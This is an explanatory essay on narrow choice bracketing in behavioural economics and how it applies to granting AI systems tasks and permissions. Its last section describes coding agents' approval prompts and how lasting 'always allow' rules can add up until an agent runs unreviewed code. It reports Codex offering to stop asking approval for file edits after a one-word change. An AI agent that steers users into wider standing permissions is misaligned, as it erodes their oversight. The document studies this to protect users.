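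A narrow bracket can help people make a sacrifice that is good for them, such as saving. Rai and colleagues describe a study by Hershfield and colleagues (2020) of a savings programme that took $150 a month, $35 a week or $5 a day. Consumers were 45% more likely to join the weekly version than the monthly one, and about four times as likely to join the daily version. Each narrower bracket made the same sacrifice seem smaller. But a company could describe the cost of an AI service in the same way, and customers might then agree to a sum they would otherwise have refused.

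Some people seem willing to pay extra for a narrow bracket. In *Self-Control and Overconsumption*, Ho (2026) examined the purchases of more than 10,000 smokers at 121 convenience stores. Many passed up multi-pack discounts and repeatedly bought single packs. The same smokers took multi-unit discounts on other products at typical rates, which suggests that they weren't just short of cash. Ho interprets buying single packs as a form of self-control. Thinking about a year of cigarettes might help a smoker quit, but buying a large supply probably wouldn't.

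### A rule for each occasion

Suppose a writer decides always to produce a first draft before asking an AI system for help. She brackets broadly when she adopts the rule for all her future work, even though she applies it to one piece at a time. Similarly, the Aarhus students planned the whole week when they set all five daily goals in one sitting, then kept a separate account for each day. A writer who decides every morning whether to draft first has no earlier commitment to keep.

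A rule of this kind could protect someone better than a periodic review if she already knows which total she wants but gives in to temptation along the way. A trainee solicitor who has 20 letters to write each month might want to draft at least ten herself, so that she learns how. If she reviews her work on the last day of the month and finds that she drafted only three, she can't get the month's practice back. She can only promise to draft more next month, and under a monthly target she can put that off too. If her rule had been to draft every letter to a new client herself, she would have noticed the first time she broke it.

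The Aarhus results suggest that she may also set a higher standard if she asks herself what she should do with each type of letter than if she picks a monthly share. This would be like the students aiming for 789 tables instead of 682, but counting zeros for money is very different from learning to write legal letters.

The rule also has to suit the work. Drafting a two-line confirmation teaches her nothing, and a rule that makes her do it will soon seem pointless. A single lapse may lead her to abandon the rule. Rai and colleagues cite research on dieters who, after exceeding a daily calorie limit, often gave up and overate. They also cite an experiment by Sharif and Shu in which people did better with a strict goal that included a few emergency exceptions, such as going to the gym seven days a week with two skips allowed. The solicitor could let herself skip the first draft twice a week,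 but she would have to fix that number in advance, or she could excuse every skipped draft as "just this once".

Rules for single occasions work less well when the harm comes from a combination, such as permission to both read and send mail. If the solicitor grants each permission only when a task needs it, she follows her rule both times and still ends up granting the risky pair. More willpower wouldn't help her, because neither request is a temptation.

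## When seeing the total makes people buy fewer lottery tickets or accept more bets

A wider bracket led people to order less pudding but buy more concert tickets. In experiments on bets, it likewise reduced betting in some cases and increased it in others. Haisley, Mostafa and Loewenstein (2008) studied state lottery tickets in *Myopic risk-seeking*. American players lose an average of about 47 cents of every dollar they spend on these tickets, and poorer Americans spend a larger share of their income on the lottery than richer ones do. The researchers approached people waiting for buses at the Greyhound station in Pittsburgh, many of whom had low incomes.

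In the first experiment, 122 people earned $5 by filling in a survey about the city and could then spend it on $1 scratch tickets. One group received the money a dollar at a time and decided after each dollar whether to buy a ticket. A second group received all $5 at once and chose how many tickets to buy. A third could buy either five tickets or none.

| How people decided | Participants | Average tickets bought |
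|---|---|---|
| Five decisions, one ticket each | 43 | 1.58 |
| One decision, zero to five tickets | 40 | 0.75 |
| One decision, five tickets or none | 39 | 0.64 |

People who decided on one ticket at a time bought more than twice as many as the others. They couldn't scratch any tickets until the end, so they knew no more about their luck than the other groups did. Nobody saw the odds or a total cost, but anyone can work out that five tickets cost $5.

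The design leaves some doubt about the cause. The first group also received its pay in single dollars, and people may give up a single dollar more easily than part of a $5 payment. Some people may also have found it awkward to refuse five times in a row.

The third group's average was low because 87% bought nothing, but the other five people bought all five tickets. In the group that could choose any number, only one person bought all five. An AI assistant that offers five permissions as a single package might similarly lead most people to refuse and a few to grant more than they would have if asked about each permission separately.

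Seeing their tickets lose may not teach regular players to buy fewer. In a second experiment, with 117 people, Haisley and colleagues asked one group to scratch each ticket before deciding on the next, and this group bought 1.79 tickets on average. People who decided one at a time without scratching bought 1.45, and people who made a single decision bought 0.71. The difference between 1.79 and 0.71 was statistically reliable, but the difference between 1.45 and 0.71 could have been due to chance (p = 0.12).

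People who had just scratched a losing ticket were more likely to buy another than people who had just won something, perhaps because they wanted their money back or felt that a win was due. This result rests on only 57 decisions. Someone whose AI system has just botched a spreadsheet may similarly keep prompting it.

### Why one dollar seems to cost nothing

Haisley and colleagues explain the extra tickets partly by the peanuts effect, people's tendency to gamble more readily when the stakes are tiny. Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952 that people give too little weight to very small gains and losses, so that losing $5 feels more than five times as bad as losing $1. Someone who considers one ticket at a time therefore never weighs a cost large enough to matter to them.

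The appeal of lottery tickets doesn't grow as fast as their total cost. People tend to overrate tiny chances, but they hardly distinguish one in a thousand from two in a thousand. A second ticket therefore doubles the cost but adds little to the buyer's hope of winning. It probably adds less excitement than the first ticket too, since the first has already taken the buyer from no chance to some chance.

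Wong and Feldman tested the peanuts effect in the fourth study of their replication. Some participants imagined choosing between $1 for certain and a 10% chance of $10, and others between $100 for certain and a 10% chance of $1,000. In both cases the two options are worth the same on average. At the small stakes 46% took the sure gain, compared with 82% at the large stakes. (A table in the replication seems to swap the two row labels, which makes the bet look more popular at large stakes.)

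Each participant made only one of these choices, so the study varied the size of the stakes but not the bracketing. To connect the two, Wong and Feldman suggest comparing one large bet with a series of small bets that add up to it. The lottery experiment came close to this, though $5 is still a small sum for many people.

Haisley and colleagues expect richer people to dismiss larger amounts as peanuts, and larger firms may likewise dismiss larger handovers to AI. Sharing ten customer records with an AI system may seem trivial to a firm with 40,000 customers, but for a sole trader with 50 clients, it is a fifth of the list.

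They suggest selling tickets in packs of five, which might reduce purchases most among poorer players. But they want a trial first, because a gambler who depends on a daily ticket might start buying a daily pack. They also accept that people enjoy playing, so they can't be sure that buying fewer tickets would make anyone better off.

### One choice with nine consequences

Some costs are easy to ignore because they come later. Psychologists call this delay discounting, and they often describe it with the formula

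V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is the amount, D is the delay, k measures the person's impatience, and V is what the amount seems worth now. With this formula, value falls quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones.

Stein and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, using a discount rate (k) of 0.003 per day. To a person with that rate, $900 in a year seems worth about $430 today, so she would rather have $450 now. But suppose she must make a single choice between three payments of $150, made today, in one year and in two years, and three payments of $300, made in one, two and three years. The first series seems worth about $269 and the second about $307, so she chooses to wait. The totals are still $450 and $900, but now only a third of the smaller sum arrives immediately.

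The preferences reverse for losses. She would rather lose $900 in a year than $450 today, but when she makes one choice for three losses together, she prefers the smaller, earlier ones.

To test this, Stein and colleagues recruited 302 people who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day. They first measured the delay at which $900 lost half its value to each person, then used that delay to space the outcomes in the main task. Each choice in that task led to one, three or nine imaginary gains or losses, and the delayed amounts always added up to $900.

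Bundling the outcomes made people give more weight to the later amounts, and the effect was larger for losses than for gains. Stein and colleagues suggest describing to smokers in treatment both the health they would gain by quitting and the health they would lose by continuing. However, the participants made choices about money, and the study did not test whether anyone smoked less.

A junior analyst faces a similar delay when she lets an AI system build a financial model for her. She saves an afternoon now but may struggle later when a client asks how such a model works. If she thinks about a single model, the free afternoon is immediate and the trouble with the client is a year away. If she makes one decision about all of this year's models, most of the free afternoons are also in the future, so the loss of skill should weigh more heavily. Unlike in the experiment, where one choice fixed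 the whole series, she can change her mind when the next model is due.

### Good bets that people refuse

People also refuse bets that would benefit them. Suppose someone offers an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The bet is worth $50 on average, but many people turn it down because losses matter more to them than gains.

Suppose someone feels the loss of a dollar as strongly as a gain of $2.50. To her, an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 is worth half of 200 minus half of 250, or −25. Two plays give a 25% chance of winning $400, a 50% chance of winning $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200, which she would value at 100 + 50 − 125 = 25. She should accept two plays together, but she will refuse both if she considers them separately. Over 100 plays, the chance of losing money overall is only about 1 in 2,300.

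Economists call this combination of loss aversion and narrow bracketing "myopic loss aversion". Benartzi and Thaler (1999), in *Risk Aversion or Myopia*, found that many people who refused a series of favourable bets accepted it when they saw the odds of each possible total. They also found that workers put more of their retirement savings into stocks when they saw long-term returns instead of one-year returns.

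Webb and Shu (2017), in *Is broad bracketing always better*, repeated the study of bets with 144 people online and added bets that lose money on average. One favourable bet, to be played 90 times, gave a 10% chance of winning 75 cents and a 90% chance of losing 1 cent each time. Participants chose between this bet, worth about $6 on average over all 90 plays, and a sure $3. For the losing bets, the alternative was a sure loss smaller than the bet's average loss. Each person saw some bets described in words and others as a chart of the possible totals.

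| Type of bet | Chose the bet when described in words | Chose the bet when totals charted |
|---|---|---|
| Gains money on average | 34% | 72% |
| Loses money on average | 42% | 8% |
| Can only lose money | 43% | 11% |

The same kind of display therefore made people accept more of the good bets and fewer of the bad ones. The evidence is somewhat better for the good bets, because ten randomly chosen participants played one of them for real money, while the choices about bad bets were hypothetical.

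In a second study, with 291 people, Webb and Shu tested whether a reminder that the bet would repeat was enough to change people's choices. They drew each play as a block of red and black dots, so a bet with 120 plays had 120 blocks. The blocks had no reliable effect on any type of bet, while the chart of totals again made people more likely to accept some bets and less likely to accept others. People who saw the chart rated the number of plays as less important to their decision. Webb and Shu suspect that many participants in the first study never realised that the words and the chart described similar bets. If so, the chart helped them choose well without making them think about repetition.

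Most of the charts left out any total with less than a 1% chance. For one of the favourable bets, 77% of people accepted when the rare totals were left out and 65% when they were included. Someone summarising an AI system's record could similarly make people more willing to use it by leaving out rare failures, even one as serious as deleting a customer database.

### Checking investments less often

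Another way to widen the bracket is to show people their results less often. Thaler, Tversky and colleagues (1997), in *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking*, found that investors who got feedback most often took the least risk and earned the least. When the researchers raised all the payoffs enough to rule out losses, investors took more risk, which fits the idea that fear of loss had held them back.

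Many later researchers used Gneezy and Potters's 1997 design. Participants receive some money in each of nine rounds and can invest any part of it. They have a one-in-three chance of making a 250% profit on the amount they invest, and otherwise they lose that amount. The average profit is about 17%. Some participants decide and see their results every round, while others make one decision for three rounds and see those results together. A person who invests the same sum three times loses money overall only if all three investments fail, which has a chance of about 30%, compared with a 67% chance of losing in a single round.

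But few real investments are so extreme. Beshears and colleagues (2017) tried gains of 25% and losses of 10%, and carried each person's balance over from round to round. They paid participants more than $200,000 in total and found no sign of myopic loss aversion in the more realistic settings.

Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, ran a larger test with 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria. They used the original design and five variations, some of which had smaller gains and losses, balances that carried over, or 30 rounds instead of nine. In all six versions, people who decided three rounds at a time invested more. Cohen's d ranged from 0.27 to 0.45, a small to medium effect. In the most realistic version, these people invested 12 percentage points more of their balance. Schwaiger and colleagues think that earlier studies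 may have missed the effect because they had too few participants.

Neither group saw a chart of combined odds. The group that invested more saw results less often and also had to commit for longer, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also doesn't show that people should look at an AI system's work less often, because a user who reads a draft can correct it before sending it, while an investor can't undo a loss by looking at it. The user may do better to check each draft but decide whether to keep the system only after seeing several months of drafts.

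### Five bets in one survey

In the fifth study of Wong and Feldman's replication, participants imagined being offered a favourable bet on each of five days, with an even chance of winning $40 or losing $25. One group decided about all five days at once, and the other decided only about the first. In the original study of 143 people, those who decided about all five days at once were more likely to take the first bet.

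In the replication, 282 of the 448 people who decided about the bets together took the first bet (62.9%), compared with 264 of the 448 who decided about only one day (58.9%). A table in the replication misprints the first figure as 36.8%. The difference could easily be chance. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from 2 percentage points in the wrong direction to 10 in the expected one. The result was similar when Wong and Feldman looked at only the 131 people who answered this problem first.

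They suspect that the one-off survey caused this result, since nobody expected to bet again. They propose repeating the study over several days, with a new bet each time.

Another possible reason is that the participants didn't see the combined odds. Five plays carry about a 19% chance of an overall loss, compared with 50% for one play, but they would have had to work that out themselves. Webb and Shu's blocks of dots required a similar calculation and also had no reliable effect.

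People at the bus station didn't see a total either, but making their decisions all at once still affected them. As with the puddings, this may be because the sum is easy. If so, listing several handovers on one page may be enough to expose an overlooked downside, but people who fear a risk may need someone to calculate the odds for them. No experiment has directly compared these two approaches.

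### When a total discourages and when it encourages

Haisley and colleagues propose that a broader bracket brings people closer to choosing the option with the higher average value. This is consistent with eight studies cited in *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, in which people were more likely to accept favourable bets with possible losses when they would play them many times.

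However, the average alone doesn't explain why people got the single choice wrong. The bus passengers paid too little attention to a small cost, while people who refuse a favourable bet pay too much attention to a small risk. This suggests that seeing a total discourages people who had been ignoring small costs and encourages those who had been fearing small risks. To predict how a total would change someone's use of AI, we would need to know which mistake she is making.

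Sometimes, though, seeing the total makes people warier of a bet that is in their favour. Haisley and colleagues describe a bet studied by Langer and Weber that gives a 90% chance of winning $15 and a 10% chance of losing $100. It is worth $3.50 on average, but people found it less attractive when they considered three plays together. The chance of losing money rises from 10% with one play to 27% with three, because a single loss more than wipes out two wins.

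### An AI tool that usually saves ten minutes

An AI tool can have a similar pattern of gains and losses. Suppose a bookkeeper uses one to answer routine queries. It saves her ten minutes on nine queries out of ten, but on the tenth it makes a mistake that takes her an extra hour to fix. She gains 90 minutes and loses 60 over ten queries, so the tool saves her three minutes per query on average.

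Suppose also that losing a minute bothers her twice as much as saving one pleases her. The table shows how the tool would look to her if she considered different numbers of queries together, assuming each mistake is independent of the others.

| Queries considered together | Average time saved | Chance of losing time overall | Value to her, with lost minutes counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 minutes | 10% | −3 |
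| 3 | 9 minutes | 27% | −4 |
| 20 | 1 hour | 32% | 43 |
| 100 | 5 hours | 7% | 291 |

If she considers one query at a time, she refuses to use the tool. Three queries together look slightly worse to her than one, as in Langer and Weber's bet. She accepts 20 because the expected total saving has grown to an hour, even though she is more likely to lose time overall than with three. Over 100 queries, she can expect to save about five hours. If her aim is to save time, she is right to hand over more work once she sees the larger total.

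A different total would discourage her. Suppose she also spends four minutes per query writing the request and reading the answer, but doesn't count that time because each occasion is so short. She then loses an average of one minute per query instead of saving three. Over 100 queries she loses 100 minutes, and she would be right to use the tool less once she saw that total.

She could make both mistakes at once, worrying too much about the occasional lost hour while ignoring the four minutes of uncounted work on each query. With these numbers, the tool isn't worth using. If the uncounted work took only one minute, the tool would save her two minutes per query on average, and seeing the total should encourage her to use it more.

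A large number of queries protects her only if the mistakes are mostly unrelated. If a software update makes the tool misread every invoice for a month, she could lose dozens of hours at once, and the 7% in the table would be far too low. The table also assumes she can fix every mistake within an hour. If the tool once sends a client's bank details to a stranger, she can't make up for it with the time she saved on other queries.

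## How many people bracket narrowly, tested with work and portfolio choices

The experiments so far mostly compared groups that saw different displays. Such comparisons don't tell us how any particular person brackets.

Individual answers to the paired gambles often don't show how a person brackets. Someone who chooses the worse pair, the sure gain with the risky loss, can't be bracketing broadly. But someone who takes both sure options may have added everything up and decided to avoid risk, or may have avoided it in each decision separately. Ellis and Freeman point out that no answer to the gambles could show that a person is not a narrow bracketer. When Rabin and Weizsäcker's laboratory participants played for real money, 72% gave answers that fit both kinds of bracketing.

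### Two shops and one basket

Ellis and Freeman designed choices in which either description could prove wrong. They recruited 302 students at two Canadian laboratories, and each took part in one of three experiments, which involved investing tokens, dividing money between two strangers, or shopping for imaginary fruit. Everyone made five decisions on paper. Three of the decisions had one part, and two had two parts on separate pages, under a cover sheet that gave the number of parts. Afterward, the researchers picked one decision at random, added up the participant's choices across all its parts, and paid out on the total.

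In the shopping experiment, the payment in dollars was

pay = ⅖ (√apples + √oranges)².

This formula pays more for a mixed basket. Ten apples and ten oranges are worth $16, while 20 apples are worth $8. Participants had a table of payments, so they didn't need to calculate square roots.

In one two-part decision, participants had 30 tokens to spend in the first part, where apples and oranges cost 3 tokens each. In the second part they had 24 tokens, and apples still cost 3 but oranges cost 2. The parts were like two shops, each with its own vouchers.

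| Kind of bracketing | First shop | Second shop | Combined basket | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 5 apples, 5 oranges | 4 apples, 6 oranges | 9 apples, 11 oranges | $15.96 |
| Broad | 10 apples | 12 oranges | 10 apples, 12 oranges | $17.56 |

The narrow bracketer buys the best mixture in each shop. The broad bracketer buys all her oranges where they are cheap and spends her other vouchers on apples, so she ends up with one more of each fruit. Her choices look foolish if we consider each shop separately, because ten apples would pay $4 while the narrow bracketer's five of each would pay $8.

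Another of the five decisions offered only the second shop's choices. Tokens and prices were both doubled, so the options were the same. A narrow bracketer should buy four apples and six oranges in both decisions, while a broad bracketer should buy that mixture only when the second shop is the only one.

Researchers needed this kind of comparison more in the other two experiments, because they can't know in advance how much risk a person likes or how fair she wants to be, but they can check whether she is consistent. A narrow bracketer should make the same choice whenever the same part comes up again, and a broad bracketer should reach the same total whenever two decisions both allow that total.

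In one investment decision, participants divided 10 tokens between an asset that paid $1 per token if a die landed on 1 to 3 and an asset that paid $1.20 per token if it landed on 4 to 6. They also divided 16 tokens between two assets that paid $1 per token, one on the same low rolls and the other on the same high rolls. The most common answer was a nearly even split in each part, which paid $12 on a low roll and $15.20 on a high one, or $13.60 on average. Putting all 10 tokens on a high roll and 14 of the 16 on a low one would have guaranteed $14. Only one of the 99 participants came close to doing this.

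### From 40% to 74%

In the published 2024 version of their paper, Ellis and Freeman report that 40–43% of participants in each experiment made choices consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16% with broad bracketing. These figures allow for two small mistakes, such as putting two tokens in the wrong place. About half of the participants fit neither description.

Ellis and Freeman also considered people who give the other part some weight, but not full weight. This third description is hard to compare with the others because it allows so many patterns of choice. There were about 63 million ways to complete the five investment decisions. If people treat low and high rolls alike, narrow bracketing allows only 6 of these, or 606 with two slips. Partly narrow bracketing allows 35,797 with no slips, so it would fit more people even if it were no closer to the truth.

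To make the adjustment, Ellis and Freeman counted how many slips each description needed to fit a person's choices and how many patterns it allowed with that many slips. They then chose the description that allowed the fewest patterns. Suppose partly narrow bracketing fits someone exactly and narrow bracketing fits her with two slips. Partly narrow bracketing with no slips allows 35,797 patterns, while narrow bracketing with two slips allows only 606. They would call her a narrow bracketer, because she is much less likely to match one of the 606 by luck. They left people unclassified if every description had to allow more than a million patterns to fit their choices.

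After this adjustment, narrow bracketing best describes 74% of people, broad bracketing 13% and something in between 6%. A 2023 version of the paper breaks the results down by experiment:

| Experiment | People | Narrow | Broad | In between | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing | 99 | 78% | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| Dividing money | 102 | 75% | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| Shopping | 101 | 67% | 27% | 5% | 1% |

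The 74% includes many people who made more than two slips but whose choices were still closer to narrow bracketing than to any other pattern considered, so it is a weaker claim than the 40–43%. Ellis and Freeman can't say why broad bracketing was so much more common in shopping. The task may have felt more natural, or having one objectively best answer may have helped.

General confusion doesn't seem to explain narrow bracketing. Ellis and Freeman found that 91% of choices in the one-part shopping decisions earned the most money possible. In one of these decisions, narrow and broad bracketers lost almost the same amount, 3 and 4 cents. But in the two-part decisions, narrow bracketers earned an average of $1.34 less than broad bracketers, when a perfect shopper would have earned about $17.

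Some people may instead dislike the extreme choices that broad bracketing requires here, such as spending everything in a shop on apples. To check this, Ellis and Freeman relaxed one of their tests in the other two experiments so that people could stop two tokens short of the extreme. With two slips also allowed, another 14 people passed in the investment experiment and another three passed when dividing money, too few to change the overall result.

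Averages would have hidden most of the differences between people. The average shopper's choices fit neither narrow nor broad bracketing, which suggests something in between, but the researchers placed only five people there. A company might make a similar mistake about its AI product by concluding from an average that typical users give some weight to the permissions they have already granted, when most may give them none and a few may consider them fully.

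Someone who saw only one part would also misjudge the broad bracketers. When dividing money between two strangers, all ten gave $14 to one person and $2 to the other in one part, which looks unfair. In the other part they gave the first person nothing and the second $12, so each stranger got $14 in total. A manager who hands all of her scheduling and none of her correspondence to an AI system may likewise have a sensible balance in mind that can't be seen from either decision alone.

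### Extra work on top of work already owed

Finding the best basket takes some searching, so perhaps people bracket narrowly because the broad solution is too hard. Work provides a simpler test. Suppose a typist finds each page more tiresome than the last, so that she would need £1 to make up for typing 10 pages and £4 for typing 20. She already owes 10 pages, and someone offers her £2 to type 10 more. She would need £3 to make up for the extra pages, so she should refuse. If she ignores the pages she already owes, she will think £1 is enough and accept.

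To avoid this mistake, she only has to add 10 and 10, not combine odds or compare dozens of baskets, so it is hard to defend her narrow bracket as a way of saving effort. She might also misjudge how tired she will be by the twentieth page, but that is a different error from leaving out the first ten pages.

In one experiment, people chose whether to take on extra work beyond what they already owed, and the researchers varied the amount of work between groups. The results ruled out broad bracketing and were compatible with narrow bracketing. The evidence against broad bracketing is stronger than the evidence for narrow bracketing, because the test could miss slight attention to the work already owed. The test also works only if people who consider both amounts of work together would want different pay for the same extra work when they already owe more.

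In a second experiment, the same researchers tried to exploit such price differences by trading with participants. When the differences came from varying amounts of money, they classified 50% of people as narrow bracketers and 15% as broad. But when the differences came from attitudes to risk that standard economic theory rules out, 14% were narrow and 46% were broad. When the differences came from people reversing their preferences between the same options, 26% were narrow and 38% were broad. In each case, more than a third of people fit neither description.

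These reversals make it doubtful that a fixed share of the population brackets narrowly. Ellis and Freeman suggested in an earlier version of their paper that narrow bracketing may be a rule of thumb instead of a settled preference, and people can use a rule of thumb for some choices and not others. We therefore shouldn't expect 74% of AI users to bracket their handovers narrowly just because 74% of students did so with tokens and fruit.

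### People in between

Most of these tests classify each person as either a narrow bracketer or not. *Too risky to hedge* (Zheng and Zhou, 2025) instead measures how narrowly each person brackets, using choices about gambling and insurance. In one task, participants received €10 and said how much of it they would pay for a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning €10. In another, they already stood to win €10 if, and only if, the ticket lost. Buying the ticket then guaranteed them €10, so it worked as insurance.

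A cautious person who considers both risks together should pay less than €5 for the ticket as a gamble and more than €5 for it as insurance. A completely narrow bracketer ignores the other risk and pays the same price both times. People in between give the other risk some weight, but not enough.

Zheng and Zhou asked each person about 12 such lotteries, including some that insured against a loss. People who paid less for the gambles also tended to pay less for the insurance, the opposite of what they would do if they saw that the insurance removed a risk. They also bought less insurance against possible losses than against missing out on possible gains. Newall and Cortis (2019) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in high-stakes bets on the 2015/16 English Premier League season.

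Most people were near one extreme or the other, but a substantial share were in the middle. Zheng and Zhou warn that researchers who leave out the middle group will overestimate how severe narrow bracketing is, because they will count people who partly consider the other risk as ignoring it completely.

This seems to conflict with Ellis and Freeman's result, which placed 6% of people between narrow and broad bracketing. Their adjustment makes it harder to be classified in that group, because partly narrow bracketing allows so many patterns of choice. But in the shopping experiment, where they knew what each basket was worth, they could also estimate how much weight each person gave to the combined basket, and hardly anyone was in the middle. Zheng and Zhou collected more detailed answers from each person, but they had to assume a particular theory of how people value gains and losses to estimate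 the degree of bracketing. If that theory is wrong for some people, the error could account for part of their middle group. The type of choice may also matter, since it is easier to sense roughly that a ticket offsets a risk than to partly notice that a shop is cheaper.

It is also unclear who brackets narrowly. Zheng and Zhou found that narrow bracketing's links with gender and skill with numbers were weaker than estimates based on group averages suggest, and that its link with cognitive ability changed direction depending on the method. They cite a 2019 study by Koch and Nafziger that found more consistent evidence for self-control than for limited mental capacity as an explanation. A company therefore can't assume that customers who are better with numbers will consider the combined effect of the tasks they hand to AI without help.

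### One more handover

The typist is like a principal who has handed 15 tasks to an AI system and is considering a sixteenth. In both cases, the earlier commitments affect the right answer but aren't part of the question. The typist ignores pages she knows she owes, so a principal could likewise ignore tasks she knows the AI system already does.

However, a principal often doesn't know what she will lose by handing over one more task, whereas the participants were told the payments and, when shopping, had a table of values. A principal who hands over a sixteenth task may have considered the other 15 but not realised that they weaken her ability to check this one. More information about that effect would help her, but a narrow bracketer would still need to connect that information with the tasks she has already handed over.

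Time between choices could make narrow bracketing more or less common. Participants saw both parts within minutes and still mostly treated them separately, so people might bracket even more narrowly when handovers are several months apart. Ellis and Freeman note that time also allows more kinds of mistakes, since a person can take past choices into account but neglect future ones, or the reverse. On the other hand, the typist may remember the first ten pages because she can still feel the effect in her fingers. A principal who is losing a skill might get no such reminder until the AI system fails and she has to do the work herself.

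Unlike the typist, who can't drop the pages she owes, a principal can usually take a task back, so she could accept the sixteenth handover and cancel a less useful one.

Someone who considers handovers together could also hand over everything in one area and nothing in another, like the broad bracketer in the two shops. Suppose a translator gets ten contracts and ten brochures each month and wants to translate ten documents herself to stay in practice. An AI system saves her an hour on each contract but only 20 minutes on each brochure, because she has to rewrite the jokes. If she hands over half of each kind, she saves 400 minutes. If she hands over all the contracts and none of the brochures, she saves 600 minutes and still translates ten documents.

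But in the experiment, apples from the two shops were equally good. Translating brochures may not keep her in practice for contracts, and if she can no longer check the contracts, the even split might have been wiser.

### What a reminder can do

Ellis and Freeman's participants already knew that their choices were connected, because before they started they had to work out a payment from a two-part decision, and the experimenter corrected any mistakes. Telling them about the connection, which would be the simplest remedy, would therefore have given them no new information.

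Ellis and Freeman then tried two stronger prompts in an online version of the investment experiment with 200 Americans. They told some people to examine both accounts before investing, tested them on this instruction and repeated it above each two-part decision. They also showed some people both parts side by side, while others had to click between tabs. Neither change had a detectable effect on bracketing. Only two of the 200 people bracketed broadly, and narrow bracketing best described the choices of 84.5%.

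The instruction changed where people looked. Among the 102 people with tabs, 28 opened both before making their final choices in both two-part decisions, and 22 of those 28 had received the instruction. But 21 of the 28 (75%) were still narrow bracketers, compared with 61 of the other 74 (82%), a difference that could easily be chance.

Calculating the total for one combination didn't always lead people to bracket broadly, since they could do that without looking for a better combination. Ellis and Freeman gave 46 online shoppers a calculator, and 16 of them used it to value at least one basket that they could get only by combining both parts. Nine of those 16 were still narrow bracketers, and only three were broad bracketers.

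Ellis and Freeman caution against drawing strong conclusions from these results, because broad bracketing was so rare online that the effect of even a helpful prompt might have gone undetected. They suspect that decision aids or more forceful prompts would work better. The results also seem to conflict with the York University manuscript, in which an association between choices could prompt broader bracketing.

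Some reminders do appear to change choices. Zheng and Zhou describe a study by Guiso (2015), who offered people an imaginary bet with an even chance of winning €180 or losing €100. People were less likely to refuse it if he had first reminded them that their own earnings were uncertain. He had pointed them to a specific large risk, which may have made €100 seem small, whereas an instruction to examine both accounts leaves people to work out for themselves why the other account matters.

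The results therefore suggest that it would do little good for a settings page to say "These permissions work together, so please review them all before continuing." More users might scroll to the bottom, but most would probably still judge each switch separately. The results also give little reason to expect much from putting the switches on one screen, or from a quiz to confirm that users know the permissions interact. They aren't evidence against displaying the combined effect of the switches, since nobody in these experiments saw the best combinations already worked out.

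## Approving an AI agent's actions one at a time or by standing rules

Users often grant permissions in the middle of a task, when an AI agent stops to ask, rather than on a settings page. Coding agents are the best-documented case. They edit files, run commands and fetch material from the internet on the user's own computer, and they need approval for many of these steps. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found per-action approval in 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined. With this kind of approval, the user sees one action and has to answer before the work can continue.

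### One question with four answers

Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example in its documentation. The agent wants to run a project's tests. The screen describes the action as "Run the test suite", shows the command `npm test` and asks whether to proceed. The user has four options:

| Answer | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Yes | This test run |
| Yes, and don't ask again for `npm test *` | All later commands of this form in the same project |
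| Yes, and switch to auto mode | Who checks later actions, because an AI classifier takes over from the user |
| No | This test run |

The asterisk stands for any further text. Claude Code saves the second answer as a rule, which applies to every future session on the project until someone removes it. A lasting approval for file changes ends with the session, according to Anthropic. One click on either kind of approval, or on the switch to auto mode, can settle hundreds of future actions, but the screen describes only a single action.

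Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow, so the user can see which commands the rule covers. But `npm test` runs whatever the project's test script contains at the time, and that script may change after she approves the command. The example prompt also doesn't show the rules she has already saved, though she can find those in a separate list and delete any she no longer wants.

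Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give a starker example from OpenAI's Codex. When a user asked it to replace one word in one file, Codex proposed a short script and offered to stop asking for approval to run `sed -i`, a command that edits files. A user thinking only about that word could therefore approve a whole class of future edits.

Someone who chooses a lasting approval is thinking about the future to some extent, since she wants to avoid later interruptions. But she sees only the current action when she judges the risk. She may weigh a hundred saved clicks against the danger of one test run, bracketing the nuisance broadly and the harm narrowly.

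Lasting approvals can also combine to allow something riskier than either allows alone. Suppose a developer permanently allows the test command on Monday, when she has written all the tests herself. On Thursday she is tired of approving small edits, so she lets the agent edit files for the rest of the session. Each permission would be fairly safe alone, because she could read the edits before running them and the agent couldn't change the tests. Together, they let the agent write new code and run it before she has read any of it, though Thursday's prompt showed her only an edit.

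Wang and colleagues worry that such permissions widen gradually and rarely shrink. They count only two systems that let users narrow an agent's permissions, although Claude Code's list of removable rules looks like another. But a user has to think of opening that list, while the agent's requests keep giving her chances to widen its permissions. Wang and colleagues propose notifying users when their "always allow" decisions have together given an attacker much more to exploit.

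### How closely people read requests

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default (respondents could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because this figure is self-reported.

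How carefully they read depended on the request. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain wider system privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. Nearly everyone was more willing to grant read-only access, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These rules of thumb are reasonable for single permissions but don't help much with a pair like the developer's edits and test runs, where the danger comes from granting both.

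The practitioners named many influences on their decisions, including the risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, and how well they knew the agent. They did not report being influenced by the permissions the agent already held. We would expect this from narrow bracketers, but the evidence is weak because the survey offered a fixed list of answers taken from the interviews. One interviewee, however, wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active, and 82% of respondents were more willing to grant a request if the agent was working in an isolated environment. Someone who relies on isolation is thinking about the worst total damage, even if she never adds up the permissions.

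In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. About 64% often did so for at least one kind. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

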